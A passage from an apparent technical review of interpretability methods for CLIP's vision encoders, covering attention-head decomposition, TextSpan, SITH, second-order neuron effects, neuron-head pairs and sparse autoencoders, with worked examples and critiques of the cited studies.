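Then they did the same with the attention layers, starting from the first and adding one layer at a time. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. They concluded that these four layers, which contain 64 of the 384 heads in ViT-L/14, construct most of the image representation.

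"Construct" is a strong word for this result, because the researchers replaced only the direct terms, and every later layer still received the original outputs of the earlier ones. Suppose an early MLP writes a vector that adds 0.05 to the cat score directly, and a late head reads that vector and adds 2 to the score as a result. Mean-ablating the MLP's direct effect would lower the score by at most 0.05, whereas switching the MLP off in the network would lower it by 2.05. The ablation attributes the 2 to the head. It therefore identifies the last step before the output, but not where the encoder detected the cat. Gandelsman and colleagues list indirect effects among the limits of their work, and they later studied these effects for single MLP neurons in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt).

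The small direct effect of the MLPs may be partly specific to ImageNet. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, kept only the attention heads of an OpenCLIP ViT-L and set every other term in the sum to zero. Average accuracy over ten data sets fell from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on SUN397, a collection of scenes, fell from 74% to 59%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because setting a term to zero removes its constant part, while replacing it with its mean does not. Still, these drops suggest that the effect described as "negligible" on ImageNet may not be negligible on other data sets.

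### TextSpan

A head's contribution lies in the same space as the text vectors, so one can compare it directly with sentences. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, looks for a short list of sentences that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output.

TextSpan first records the head's contribution for many images and encodes a large pool of candidate sentences. For each sentence, it computes the inner product with the head's contribution for every image, then the variance of these products. It adds the sentence with the largest variance to the list, removes that sentence's direction from the head's contributions and the remaining sentences, and repeats the process with what is left.

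Suppose a head produces (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) for four images, and the pool holds "red" with the vector (1, 0), "warm colours" with (0.8, 0.6) and "a triangle" with (0, 1). The variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so "red" comes first. Subtracting the "red" direction reduces the head's outputs to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and "warm colours" to (0, 0.6), and leaves "a triangle" unchanged. The variances of "warm colours" and "a triangle" are now 0.36 and 1, so "a triangle" comes second. "Warm colours" had a much higher variance at the start, but "red" already covered most of what it explained.

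The pool contained 3,498 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote when asked for general descriptions of images. After looking at the first results, the researchers asked for more sentences on certain topics, such as colours and letters. They applied TextSpan to the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14, replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto that head's 60 sentences, and replaced everything else with its mean. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

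That number is limited evidence that the sentences' meanings matter, because any 60 linearly independent sentences would cover nearly all of a head's output space. Each head in ViT-L/14 can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional image vector, and TextSpan projects the sentences into that subspace before it starts. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

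TextSpan relies on CLIP's shared space for images and text, which most vision transformers don't have. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the approach to other encoders by mapping their components' contributions linearly into CLIP's space.

### Heads with one role and heads without

For some heads, the top sentences all concern one property of the image. These examples come from ViT-L/14, whose last four layers are numbered 20 to 23:

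| Layer and head | Role | Some of the top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
| 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
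| 20, head 2 | None apparent | "Image of a police car", "Picture taken in Laos", "Desert sandstorm" |

(The suppression of letter-reading heads is the subject of *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).)

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the role names themselves after reading the sentences. A head can only be labeled with a role that sentences in the pool describe, and the pool had extra sentences about properties that had already turned up. They offer three explanations for a head like head 2 in layer 20. The head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack sentences for its role, or it may have a role only in combination with other heads. The head's list of sentences would look equally incoherent in all three cases.

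The number of heads with a clear role seems to depend on the model. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models, used ChatGPT to name most of the roles, and scored how entangled each model's heads were. A ViT-B/16 scored 0.541, and a ViT-L/14 trained on the same data scored 0.343. Results from ViT-L/14 may therefore overstate how clearly roles are divided among heads in smaller encoders.

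Basile and colleagues checked whether heads keep the same roles across data sets. They computed the principal components of each head's output, which are the directions in which it varies most, and compared those from ImageNet with those from 13 other image sets. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out for each data set, and their roles made sense for that data set. The "counting" head was highly active on MNIST and SVHN, which contain handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. So this head responds to written numerals as well as the number of things in a picture, although counting objects does not require handling numerals. A head for shades of grey behaved very differently on ImageNet and on a set of black-and-white sketches.

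They also examined how much of a head's role a single direction captures. For the letters head, the sentences that best fit its first principal component were nearly the same as those TextSpan had found for the whole head. For other heads the two lists differed substantially, so their roles are spread over several components. In the late layers, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variance on average, and a label based on five sentences can leave out most of what a head does.

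Which heads matter depends on the task. Basile and colleagues kept the best 5% of heads for each of ten data sets, about 19 heads, and set everything else to zero. This raised accuracy on MNIST from 54% to 85%, while keeping random heads gave 25%. The full model did better on several of the other data sets, and the average over all ten was 73% for the selected heads and 70% for the full model. For MNIST, most of the encoder's output seems to be noise that obscures the useful signal from the digit heads. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) similarly refines CLIP's image vector by ablating heads that hurt performance on a given task. Ranking heads by how much their removal lowers ImageNet accuracy would probably place the numeral head low, since few ImageNet classes depend on digits.

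### Removing a misleading background

If a head's label is right, ablating the head should remove the property from the encoder's answers. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds and landbirds appear in front of water or land. Models tend to go by the background and misclassify a waterbird on land. The researchers picked out all the heads whose sentences concerned geographic location or the setting of the picture, and replaced their direct contributions by the means. They measured accuracy on the worst of the groups formed by bird and background:

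| Model | Before | Best of five random sets | Location heads ablated | Lead over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.3 |

The 25-point gain for ViT-L/14 is good evidence for the labels, especially since the researchers compared it with the best result from five sets of ten random heads. The results for the other two models are less convincing. In ViT-B/16, random heads gave more than half of the improvement. ViT-H/14 remained below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two kinds of bird. The method also requires someone to know beforehand that the background is misleading.

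Because the intervention changes only the direct contributions, later layers still receive the location heads' original outputs. A stronger intervention changes a head's output in the residual stream. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) did this in the language model Mistral-7B by flipping the sign of selected heads' outputs. Flipping eight heads linked to country names, 0.8% of the total, noticeably worsened answers that were countries and had less effect on other answers. Flipping random heads from the same layers had little effect. Choosing random heads from the same layers would also be useful in the Waterbirds experiment, because a random head from an early layer has hardly any direct effect to remove.

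### Reading a head from its weights

TextSpan describes what a head does on a particular collection of images. A head that responds to X-rays would do little on ImageNet, so its description would not mention them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which avoids this problem by analyzing a head's matrix $W$ without running any images through the network.

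The method uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For a token $z$ and a head of ViT-L/14, it gives

$$Wz=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j .$$

Each part has a reading direction $u_j$, a writing direction $v_j$ and a strength $\sigma_j$. If the strength is 3 and the token's inner product with $u_j$ is 2, the head writes $6v_j$, scaled down by the attention share.

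SITH describes a writing direction in words by projecting it into the space of the text vectors and approximating it as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large public collection of everyday terms. Taking the nearest concepts produces near-synonyms that reconstruct the direction poorly. Repeatedly choosing the concept that best explains the remainder, roughly as TextSpan does, reconstructs it well but yields lists that are hard to interpret. Gentile and colleagues compromise by giving a concept a bonus if it resembles those already chosen. Because this bonus is partly responsible for the lists' coherence, that coherence is weak evidence that the direction has a single meaning. Reconstruction accuracy is a fairer test, and no method reconstructed all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Nevertheless, replacing the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions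 had a negligible effect on zero-shot accuracy.

Several of SITH's descriptions agree with earlier labels. In layer 20, TextSpan described head 4 with phrases such as "Image with a pair of subjects", and SITH describes the head's strongest direction with "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos". In layer 22, Basile and colleagues associate head 7 with seasons, and SITH describes its strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". This agreement makes it unlikely that the labels are an artifact of the ImageNet photographs. However, all three methods use CLIP's text encoder, so they would share any error it introduces.

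SITH can also divide a head's role into parts. The location head in layer 21 has a direction for "surf culture", "catalina island" and "southern california". A researcher can weaken this direction by lowering its $\sigma_j$ without changing the head's directions for other places. On Waterbirds, zeroing the strengths of background directions raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while zeroing whole heads chosen with TextSpan raised it to 68.0%. The original experiment with mean-ablation had reached 72.9%, so SITH does better only if neither method may use images for the ablation.

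The weights show what a head can write, but not what it does write for a given image. A direction with a large $\sigma_j$ contributes nothing if no token matches its $u_j$ or if the head doesn't attend to the tokens that do. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the matrices that determine where a head attends for future work.

### Where in the image the evidence comes from

Summing the contributions over layers and heads gives a vector for each patch, and its inner product with a text vector is that patch's direct contribution to the score. Plotting these contributions over the image produces a heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average heatmap for all ImageNet classes, applied a threshold, and treated everything above it as the object. Although CLIP was never trained on outlines, this classified 75.2% of the pixels correctly as object or background on 4,276 photographs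 with known outlines, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. The average overlap with the true regions (shared area divided by combined area) was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

The heatmap can also show one head's contribution to one sentence. In a photograph with the Eiffel Tower, a location head's contribution to "Photo taken in Paris, France" was largest at the patches that show the tower.

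These maps show the positions from which the heads collect information. By the last layers, however, attention has moved information between tokens many times, and the token at a given position may contain a good deal about other parts of the picture. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, therefore measured importance by causal tracing. They computed the similarity score of a picture and a phrase, then the score after adding noise to the picture. In a third run, they used the noisy picture but restored one token in one layer to its value from the clean run. The causal contribution of that token is

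$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{restored}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the clean score is 0.30, the noisy score 0.20 and the restored score 0.27, the token has recovered 70% of the loss.

Over 100 samples in CLIP, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and the patch's overlap with the object's bounding box was only 0.062. It rose slightly in the later layers but remained weak. For the phrase "the lady with the blue shirt", the most influential tokens were not necessarily inside her bounding box. Larger models that combine a vision encoder with a language model also had correlations below 0.1.

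Part of this may come from the measure of overlap, which again divides the shared area by the combined area. A patch inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of only 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues present a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as evidence of poor alignment, but its patch could lie wholly inside the box. The share of the patch that falls within the box would be a better measure. Kumar S and colleagues also report influential tokens with no overlap at all, and this objection doesn't apply to those.

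Restoring tokens one by one can also underestimate the object's effect. If 20 patches show the lady and carry similar information, restoring one of them in a noisy picture may have little effect, even though the encoder depends on them as a group. $\Gamma$ also includes all the effects a token has through later layers, while the heatmaps of Gandelsman and colleagues count only direct effects. If earlier layers have copied information about the lady into a background token, that token could have a high $\Gamma$ even though its patch doesn't show her.

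The two studies also used different tasks. The segmentation test concerns an object's class, while the tracing study concerns the match with a phrase that singles out one thing in a scene. The late heads may well gather most of their evidence about a class from tokens at the object's position, while the encoder as a whole uses much more of the picture. Computing the direct contribution and $\Gamma$ for the same tokens, pictures and phrases would show how often the two measures disagree.

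## Paths from a neuron through an attention head to the output

A late head's heatmap shows where the head gets its information, but not which parts of the network produced it. Some of it comes from MLP units in earlier layers. Gandelsman and colleagues found on ImageNet that these units have little direct effect on the image vector, but a later head can still move what a unit writes at a patch to the class token, which changes the image vector. This path from unit to head to output is the smallest two-step circuit in a CLIP vision transformer.

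### The second-order effect

A neuron's second-order effect is what it adds to the image vector through exactly one later attention head, summed over all such heads. Gandelsman and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Its formula follows from two facts about the residual stream.

First, a unit $n$ in layer $\ell$ has an activation $p_i$ on each token $i$ and a fixed list of output weights $w_n$, so it adds $p_i w_n$ to that token. Second, head $h$ of a later layer $\ell'$ adds each token to the class token after scaling it by the attention share $\alpha_{i,\ell',h}$ and multiplying it by the head's value-output matrix $W_{\ell',h}$. The unit's part of that token therefore arrives as $\alpha_{i,\ell',h}\,p_i\,W_{\ell',h}w_n$. Applying the final projection $P$ and summing gives

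$$\phi_n=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(\alpha_{i,\ell',h}\,p_i\big)\big(P\,W_{\ell',h}\,w_n\big).$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. The second is a vector that depends only on the weights, so each head has one fixed vector for each unit. (The normalisations also rescale these vectors by amounts that vary with the image, and Gandelsman and colleagues account for them as they did for the heads.)

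Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and two later heads have the fixed vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) for it. In one picture, the first head gives the patch 0.4 of its attention and the second gives it 0.1, so the unit adds (4, 1) to the image vector. In a second picture, the shares are swapped and the unit adds (1, 4). With the caption vectors from the first section, (0.8, 0.6) for the cat and (0.6, 0.8) for the bicycle, the unit favours the cat by 0.6 in the first picture and the bicycle by 0.6 in the second. The same activation can support different classes, depending on how much each head attends to the patch. If the two fixed vectors were parallel, the unit would always push in the same direction, and one description of its effect would hold for all images.

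### Which units matter by this route

Gandelsman and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. They replaced the second-order effects of all units in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

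The researchers estimate that each unit has a marked effect on under 2% of images. When they replaced a unit's effect with its average everywhere except on the images where it was large, accuracy barely changed. When they did so only on the 100 images where the effect was largest, accuracy fell significantly. A layer of ViT-B/32 has 3,072 units, so perhaps 60 of them, few enough to list, matter by this route on an average image.

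They also compared the second-order effect with the indirect effect, which one measures by replacing a unit's activation in the running network and letting everything after it respond. For the units of layer 9:

| Effect | Accuracy after ablation | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Gandelsman and colleagues explain the gap in accuracy by self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when a layer stops contributing. They count this as an advantage of the second-order effect, because it reveals functions that self-repair hides. That makes sense for finding out what a unit writes, but 52.3% is the more relevant figure for how much recognition depends on layer 9. The 29.6% comes from an image vector in which one set of terms is removed and the outputs of all later components are left unchanged, and the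 network never produces such a vector by itself.

The last column concerns how well one direction summarises a unit's effects. The researchers took a unit's largest effects and computed their first principal component, $r_n$. They then approximated the unit's effect on any image by a multiple of $r_n$ plus a constant. Replacing the real effects in a layer with these approximations barely reduced accuracy, although one direction explains less than half of the variance. Perhaps the rest is mostly irrelevant to ImageNet's classes, or the errors of thousands of units largely cancel. The researchers computed the multiple of $r_n$ from the unit's real effect on each image, so the test supports the direction but doesn't show that the effect's size can be predicted.

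### Describing the direction in words

Since $r_n$ lies in the space that images and texts share, one can write it as a weighted sum of text vectors,

$$r_n\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,t_j,$$

with only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ different from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues find the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the text that best matches the direction, refits the weights, subtracts the result and looks for the text that best matches the remainder. TextSpan, their method for heads, picks sentences that account for variation over many images, while this one only has to reconstruct a single vector.

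They tried the 10,000 and the 30,000 most common English words, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. As $m$ rose from 4 to 128, accuracy with the reconstructed directions approached that of the original model. Whole descriptions worked better than single words for small $m$, but the difference disappeared for larger $m$.

This accuracy supports the labels less than it may seem to, because an image vector in ViT-B/32 has only 512 numbers, and 128 words chosen from 30,000 can probably come fairly close to many directions that have no simple meaning. People also read only the first four or so of those words. Reconstructing random directions with the same number of words would show how much of the accuracy is due to the words' meanings.

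A negative weight in a unit's list of top texts doesn't reliably mean that the unit counts against the concept. For unit 974 in layer 9, the top single words include "runners" and "races", both with positive weights, but in the list of descriptions, "Photograph taken during a race" and "Silhouette of a running dog" have negative weights. A principal component has no natural sign, which may explain the contradiction if the researchers computed it separately for the two lists. The contradiction may also come from overlap between texts, because a text added late can have a negative weight just to correct an earlier one.

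The descriptions can be used to collect words for all the units that are strongly active on a picture. In the examples that Gandelsman and colleagues show, 29 to 59 units of layer 9 were active, and the collected words fitted the objects and places in the pictures. To their surprise, the top word for each picture came from only one or two units. Their account of self-repair assumes that many units encode the same concept, in which case the word should appear more often. Near-synonyms may hide the repetition, since one unit could be described as "yacht" and another as "boat".

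### Yachts and convertibles

Unit 2914 in layer 9 is the standard example of a polysemantic unit from this work. Its top four words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the ImageNet photographs where it has the largest effects show cars and boats. Its top descriptions include a stretch limousine, a suit with pinstripes, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

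Gandelsman and colleagues present yachts and cabriolets as separate concepts that happen to share a unit. Everything on the list except the bullmastiff could also be grouped as one concept, expensive possessions. The formula doesn't determine which description is better, but it does show that when a yacht activates the unit, the image vector also moves towards the text for a type of car.

The researchers used such overlaps to build test images that CLIP should misclassify. Take a picture of a cat that is supposed to pass for a dog. Subtracting the text vector for "cat" from the one for "dog" gives a direction $v$ in which the dog score gains on the cat score. The method selects the 100 units in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most strongly aligned with $v$, positively or negatively. It then scores every word $j$ by

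$$s_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_{j,n}\,(v\cdot r_n).$$

Suppose "elephant" has a weight of 0.8 in a unit that agrees with $v$ by 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 in a unit that agrees by −0.2. Its score is (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −0.2) = 0.3. Gandelsman and colleagues report that CLIP associates the word "elephant" with dogs, so an elephant beside the cat might change the decision.

A language model turned the 25 best words and the true class into short image descriptions, which had to avoid the wrong class, and an image generator drew 100 pictures from them. The researchers repeated this three times and removed pictures by hand if they contained the wrong object or lacked the right one. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with three alternative ways of choosing the words:

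| True class → wrong class | Random units | Words most similar to $v$ | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

CLIP classified most of the pictures correctly, so the units help to find rare errors. The comparison with the most similar words matters most because it rules out the simple explanation that the pictures contain things that obviously belong to the wrong class. The second-order effects did clearly better for dogs and deer and for ships and trucks, but for birds and frogs the three-picture difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment also uses 100 units at once, so it can't confirm the description of any single one. Switching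 off the selected units on the pictures that fooled CLIP would show whether those units caused the errors.

Segmentation provides another check on the labels. To outline an object, the researchers chose the 200 units in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the class name and averaged their activation maps. This classified 78.1% of the pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the heatmaps from the heads' direct effects. The researchers used the directions only to choose the units, and the map came from where those units were active. If the directions had little to do with what activates the units, there would be no reason to expect the activity to fall on the object.

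### Pairs of a unit and a head in the ResNet

The last layer of a CLIP ResNet has only one attention layer after it, the attention pooling, so every path from a unit to the image vector goes through exactly one head. Bu and Gandelsman give each combination of unit and head its own term. The contribution of unit $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r_{n,h}=\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_{h,i}\,z_{i,n}\Big)\,W_h^{(n)},$$

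where $z_{i,n}$ is the unit's value at token $i$ and $W_h^{(n)}$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the unit. In RN50x16, 3,072 units and 48 heads make about 147,000 of these pairs, and their sum is the image vector.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction per pair is enough to reproduce the model's full accuracy on ImageNet, 70.7%. The formula guarantees this, because the sum in brackets is a single number and a pair can therefore only add a multiple of the same row to the image vector. The 48 rows belonging to one unit don't quite point in similar directions, as the lower accuracy with one direction per unit showed earlier. In the larger RN50x64, using one direction per unit lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 71.0%, and using three raised it to 73.3%.

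The test of using one direction per unit was milder in the vision transformer than in the ResNet. In the transformer, the researchers approximated the second-order effects of one layer at a time and left the rest of the image vector exact. In the ResNet, the approximated terms make up the whole image vector, so all the errors reach the output together. So although the approximation seemed to lose almost nothing in the transformer, the results don't show that transformer units are simpler than ResNet units.

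To see how many pairs the model needs, Bu and Gandelsman ranked them by the size of their largest contributions over 1,000 images and replaced the weaker ones with their averages. Keeping the top 20% of pairs lowered accuracy by about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy almost 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of whole units, which retains the same number of pairs. Some advantage is expected, because choosing pairs individually allows every selection that choosing whole units allows and many more. But the size of the gap suggests that a useful unit matters much more through some heads than through others. The top 20% still contains about 29,000 pairs, far too many for anyone to read.

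### Is a pair easier to interpret than a unit?

Unit 624 in RN50x16 responds to butterflies. The top words for its main direction are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", with weights of 1.73, 1.69 and 1.20. For the pair of unit 624 and head 21, the top word is "butterfly", with a weight of 2.64, followed by "roses", which has a negative weight, and "grizzlies". The images with the largest contributions from this pair show butterflies on clothing, a narrower concept than the unit's.

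None of the words for the pair's direction refers to clothing, and Bu and Gandelsman found that the direction is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". In the formula, the pair always writes the same direction, roughly "butterfly", but the amount depends on the unit's activations and on where the head attends. The preference for clothing must therefore come from the attention shares, perhaps because head 21 gives more weight to the unit's positions when a butterfly appears on fabric. Since a list of words for the direction describes only what the pair adds to the image vector, a label for the pair also needs to state when the pair adds it.

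The researchers picked this pair because it matched "butterfly" best. They took two others from a random draw of four, and the results were mixed. The words for a unit whose images show routers clearly improved through head 35, from "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond" to "routers". The words for a unit for people changed from "smileys" to "cnn" through head 46. Head 21 by itself has the words "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", so the unit seems to determine the subject of a pair more than the head does.

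To look for more cases, they used ChatGPT to compare the top images of units and pairs, then inspected about five pairs for each of six units. All six had several pairs with narrower concepts. They drew the six at random from thirty units that already matched an English word well, so these units were probably easier to interpret than most.

Pairs can be polysemantic too. Bu and Gandelsman measured how tightly the top ten images for each pair and each unit cluster in an embedding space. They report that far more pairs than units have tight clusters. However, there are 48 times as many pairs, so this would be true even if the average pair's images clustered no more tightly than the average unit's. Comparing the share of pairs that have tight clusters with the share of units that do would be fairer.

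The applications give the pairs some support. One is segmentation on PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with many labelled classes. For each class, Bu and Gandelsman chose the pairs closest to the class name, multiplied each unit's activation map by its head's heatmap, and added up the products. They scored the results by the average overlap with the true regions:

| Maps | Average overlap |
|---|---|
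| Units only | 16.5% |
| Heads only | 24.7% |
| Pairs | 26.2% |
| MaskCLIP, an earlier method | 22.8% |

The heads alone beat the earlier method, and the pairs add another 1.5 points. To get 26.2% the researchers needed 20,000 pairs per class, about one in seven. With the best 100 pairs the overlap was only 20.0%, so a class in this model is spread over a great many paths. (The best comparable method for a CLIP vision transformer reached 40.1%.)

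The second application tracks how a collection of images changes over time, using Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs labeled by model year. For each of the words "yellow" and "convertible", the researchers took the five closest pairs and calculated the size of their contributions relative to the image vector. The results followed the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles across model years, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. The study doesn't compare these values with CLIP's ordinary score for "a yellow car", which might have tracked the change just as well.

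### What the paths leave out

The two decompositions cover different parts of their networks:

| | Second-order effect in the transformer | Pair in the ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting unit | Any MLP layer except the last | Last layer only |
| Heads on the path | All later heads, summed | One |
| Sum over all units | Part of the image vector | The whole image vector |
| Longer paths from the unit | Left out | None exist |
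| Changes in attention | Left out | Left out |

In the transformer, a unit's output can activate a later MLP unit, or one head can move it to another patch before a second head moves it to the class token. The second-order effect excludes both paths. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that units may influence each other, and suggest that a unit writing towards "dog" might stay inactive when another writes towards "frog". In the ResNet, no such paths start from the last layer, but the method gives no information about earlier layers, where most of the recognition may already have happened.

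Both formulas also treat the attention shares as fixed, although the units can strongly affect them. In many vision transformers, a few tokens on uninformative patches, such as plain background, grow very large and attract much of the class token's attention. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten units in layer 6. When they copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activations to zero everywhere else, the large token and the attention moved to that patch. Changing random units had little effect.

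Setting these units to zero everywhere lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Moving their activity to an extra blank token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. It therefore hardly matters where in the image these units are active, as long as attention can go to such a token. A list of words for one of these units would not describe this function, because the second-order formula includes only the value that a head picks up from the unit. The unit's influence on attention appears only in the shares $\alpha$ that multiply every other unit's activation.

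Bu and Gandelsman found something similar in the ResNet, where the last image token always receives a lot of attention and fewer than 18 units control how much. Suppose that token has 0.6 of a head's attention, and switching off one unit reduces this to 0.2. The share left for the other tokens then rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If they divide it in the same proportions as before, the head collects twice as much from each of them, although the other units' activations haven't changed. Subtracting the missing unit's terms from the image vector would therefore give a badly wrong prediction of the effect of switching it off.

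### Splitting a unit by its inputs

A neuron-head pair divides a unit by where its output goes, but a unit can also be divided by what made it fire. *PURE* (2024) does this for ResNets trained on ImageNet. It takes the images that activate a unit most strongly and groups them by the earlier units responsible for the activation. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit, without any change to the network. Of five randomly chosen units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, three were polysemantic, and *PURE* reports a clean separation for two of those.

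*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into separate subunits within the network. Suppose a unit receives weights of 2, 2 and 1 from earlier units for fur, strings and bright light. A photograph of a dog activates the earlier units by 3, 0 and 1, so they contribute 6, 0 and 1. For a violin, they contribute 0, 6 and 1. The method clusters such lists of contributions and creates a subunit for each cluster. The dog subunit gets the whole weight from fur, and the violin subunit gets the whole weight from strings. Both clusters use the light equally, so each subunit gets half of that weight. On the dog photograph, the subunits compute 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's 7.

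The sum is exact for every image, so the network's output doesn't change. Any other way of dividing the weights would also give an exact sum, so this doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Evidence for that has to come from the images that activate each subunit. By that measure, Bağcı and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of competing methods on several models, including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions.

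Splitting a neuron's activation by its inputs can separate cases that neuron-head pairs can't. In RN50, channel 11 receives the signal for footballs along the shortcut and the signal for babies from the convolutional branch, but the pooling heads receive only the sum. If a football and a baby produce the same activation on the same patch, every pair that includes channel 11 makes the same contribution for both, unless the head attends to them differently. However, splitting by inputs wouldn't isolate the butterflies on clothing if the same earlier units detect butterflies on dresses and on leaves.

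## Sparse features as the parts of a circuit

Splitting units one at a time by their inputs won't find a concept that CLIP encodes as a direction across many units, as OpenAI's researchers suspected it does with San Francisco. Many researchers therefore replace a layer's units with a larger set of learned features, usually from a sparse autoencoder, before they trace a circuit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

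Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, train sparse autoencoders on the patch tokens of CLIP's vision transformers. For a token $x$, their version computes

$$f(x)=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$.

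Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. For ViT-B/16, which represents each token with 768 numbers, the dictionary holds 24,576 features. Ro and colleagues allow an average of 30 active features per token and pick the highest scores across a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. Other researchers replace the top-k rule with a ReLU and add a penalty on the sum of the activations, so the number of active features is not set in advance.

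Suppose a layer has two units and represents cats by the direction (1, 0), cars by (0.6, 0.8) and boats by (0, 1). Let the encoder's rows equal these directions, with $b=0$ and $k=1$:

| Picture | Units | Scores (cat, car, boat) | Kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 0 | 3, 1.8, 0 | Cat, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Car | 3, 4 | 3, 5, 4 | Car, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Boat | 0, 4 | 0, 3.2, 4 | Boat, 4 | 0, 4 |

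Unit 1 has the same activation for the cat and the car, and unit 2 has the same activation for the car and the boat. After the top-k step, each picture has one active feature of its own, and the reconstruction is exact.

If one picture contains both the cat and the boat, the units are again 3 and 4, so the only active feature is "car" and the reconstruction error is still zero. A low error therefore doesn't prove that the features are right, and the method depends on such combinations being rare. If the boat is fainter and the units are 3 and 1, the top-k rule keeps only "cat" and the reconstruction is (3, 0), which leaves the boat in the error.

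Even random decoder directions can reconstruct much of a layer's activations. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, froze the decoder directions of some autoencoders at random values and trained only their other parameters. On a late layer of SigLIP, an image and text encoder similar to CLIP, these autoencoders left 14.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for fully trained ones, but used 929 active features per token instead of 223. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to CLIP's ViT-B/32, comparing the images that activate trained and random features at four levels of activation.

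### Features in CLIP's late layers

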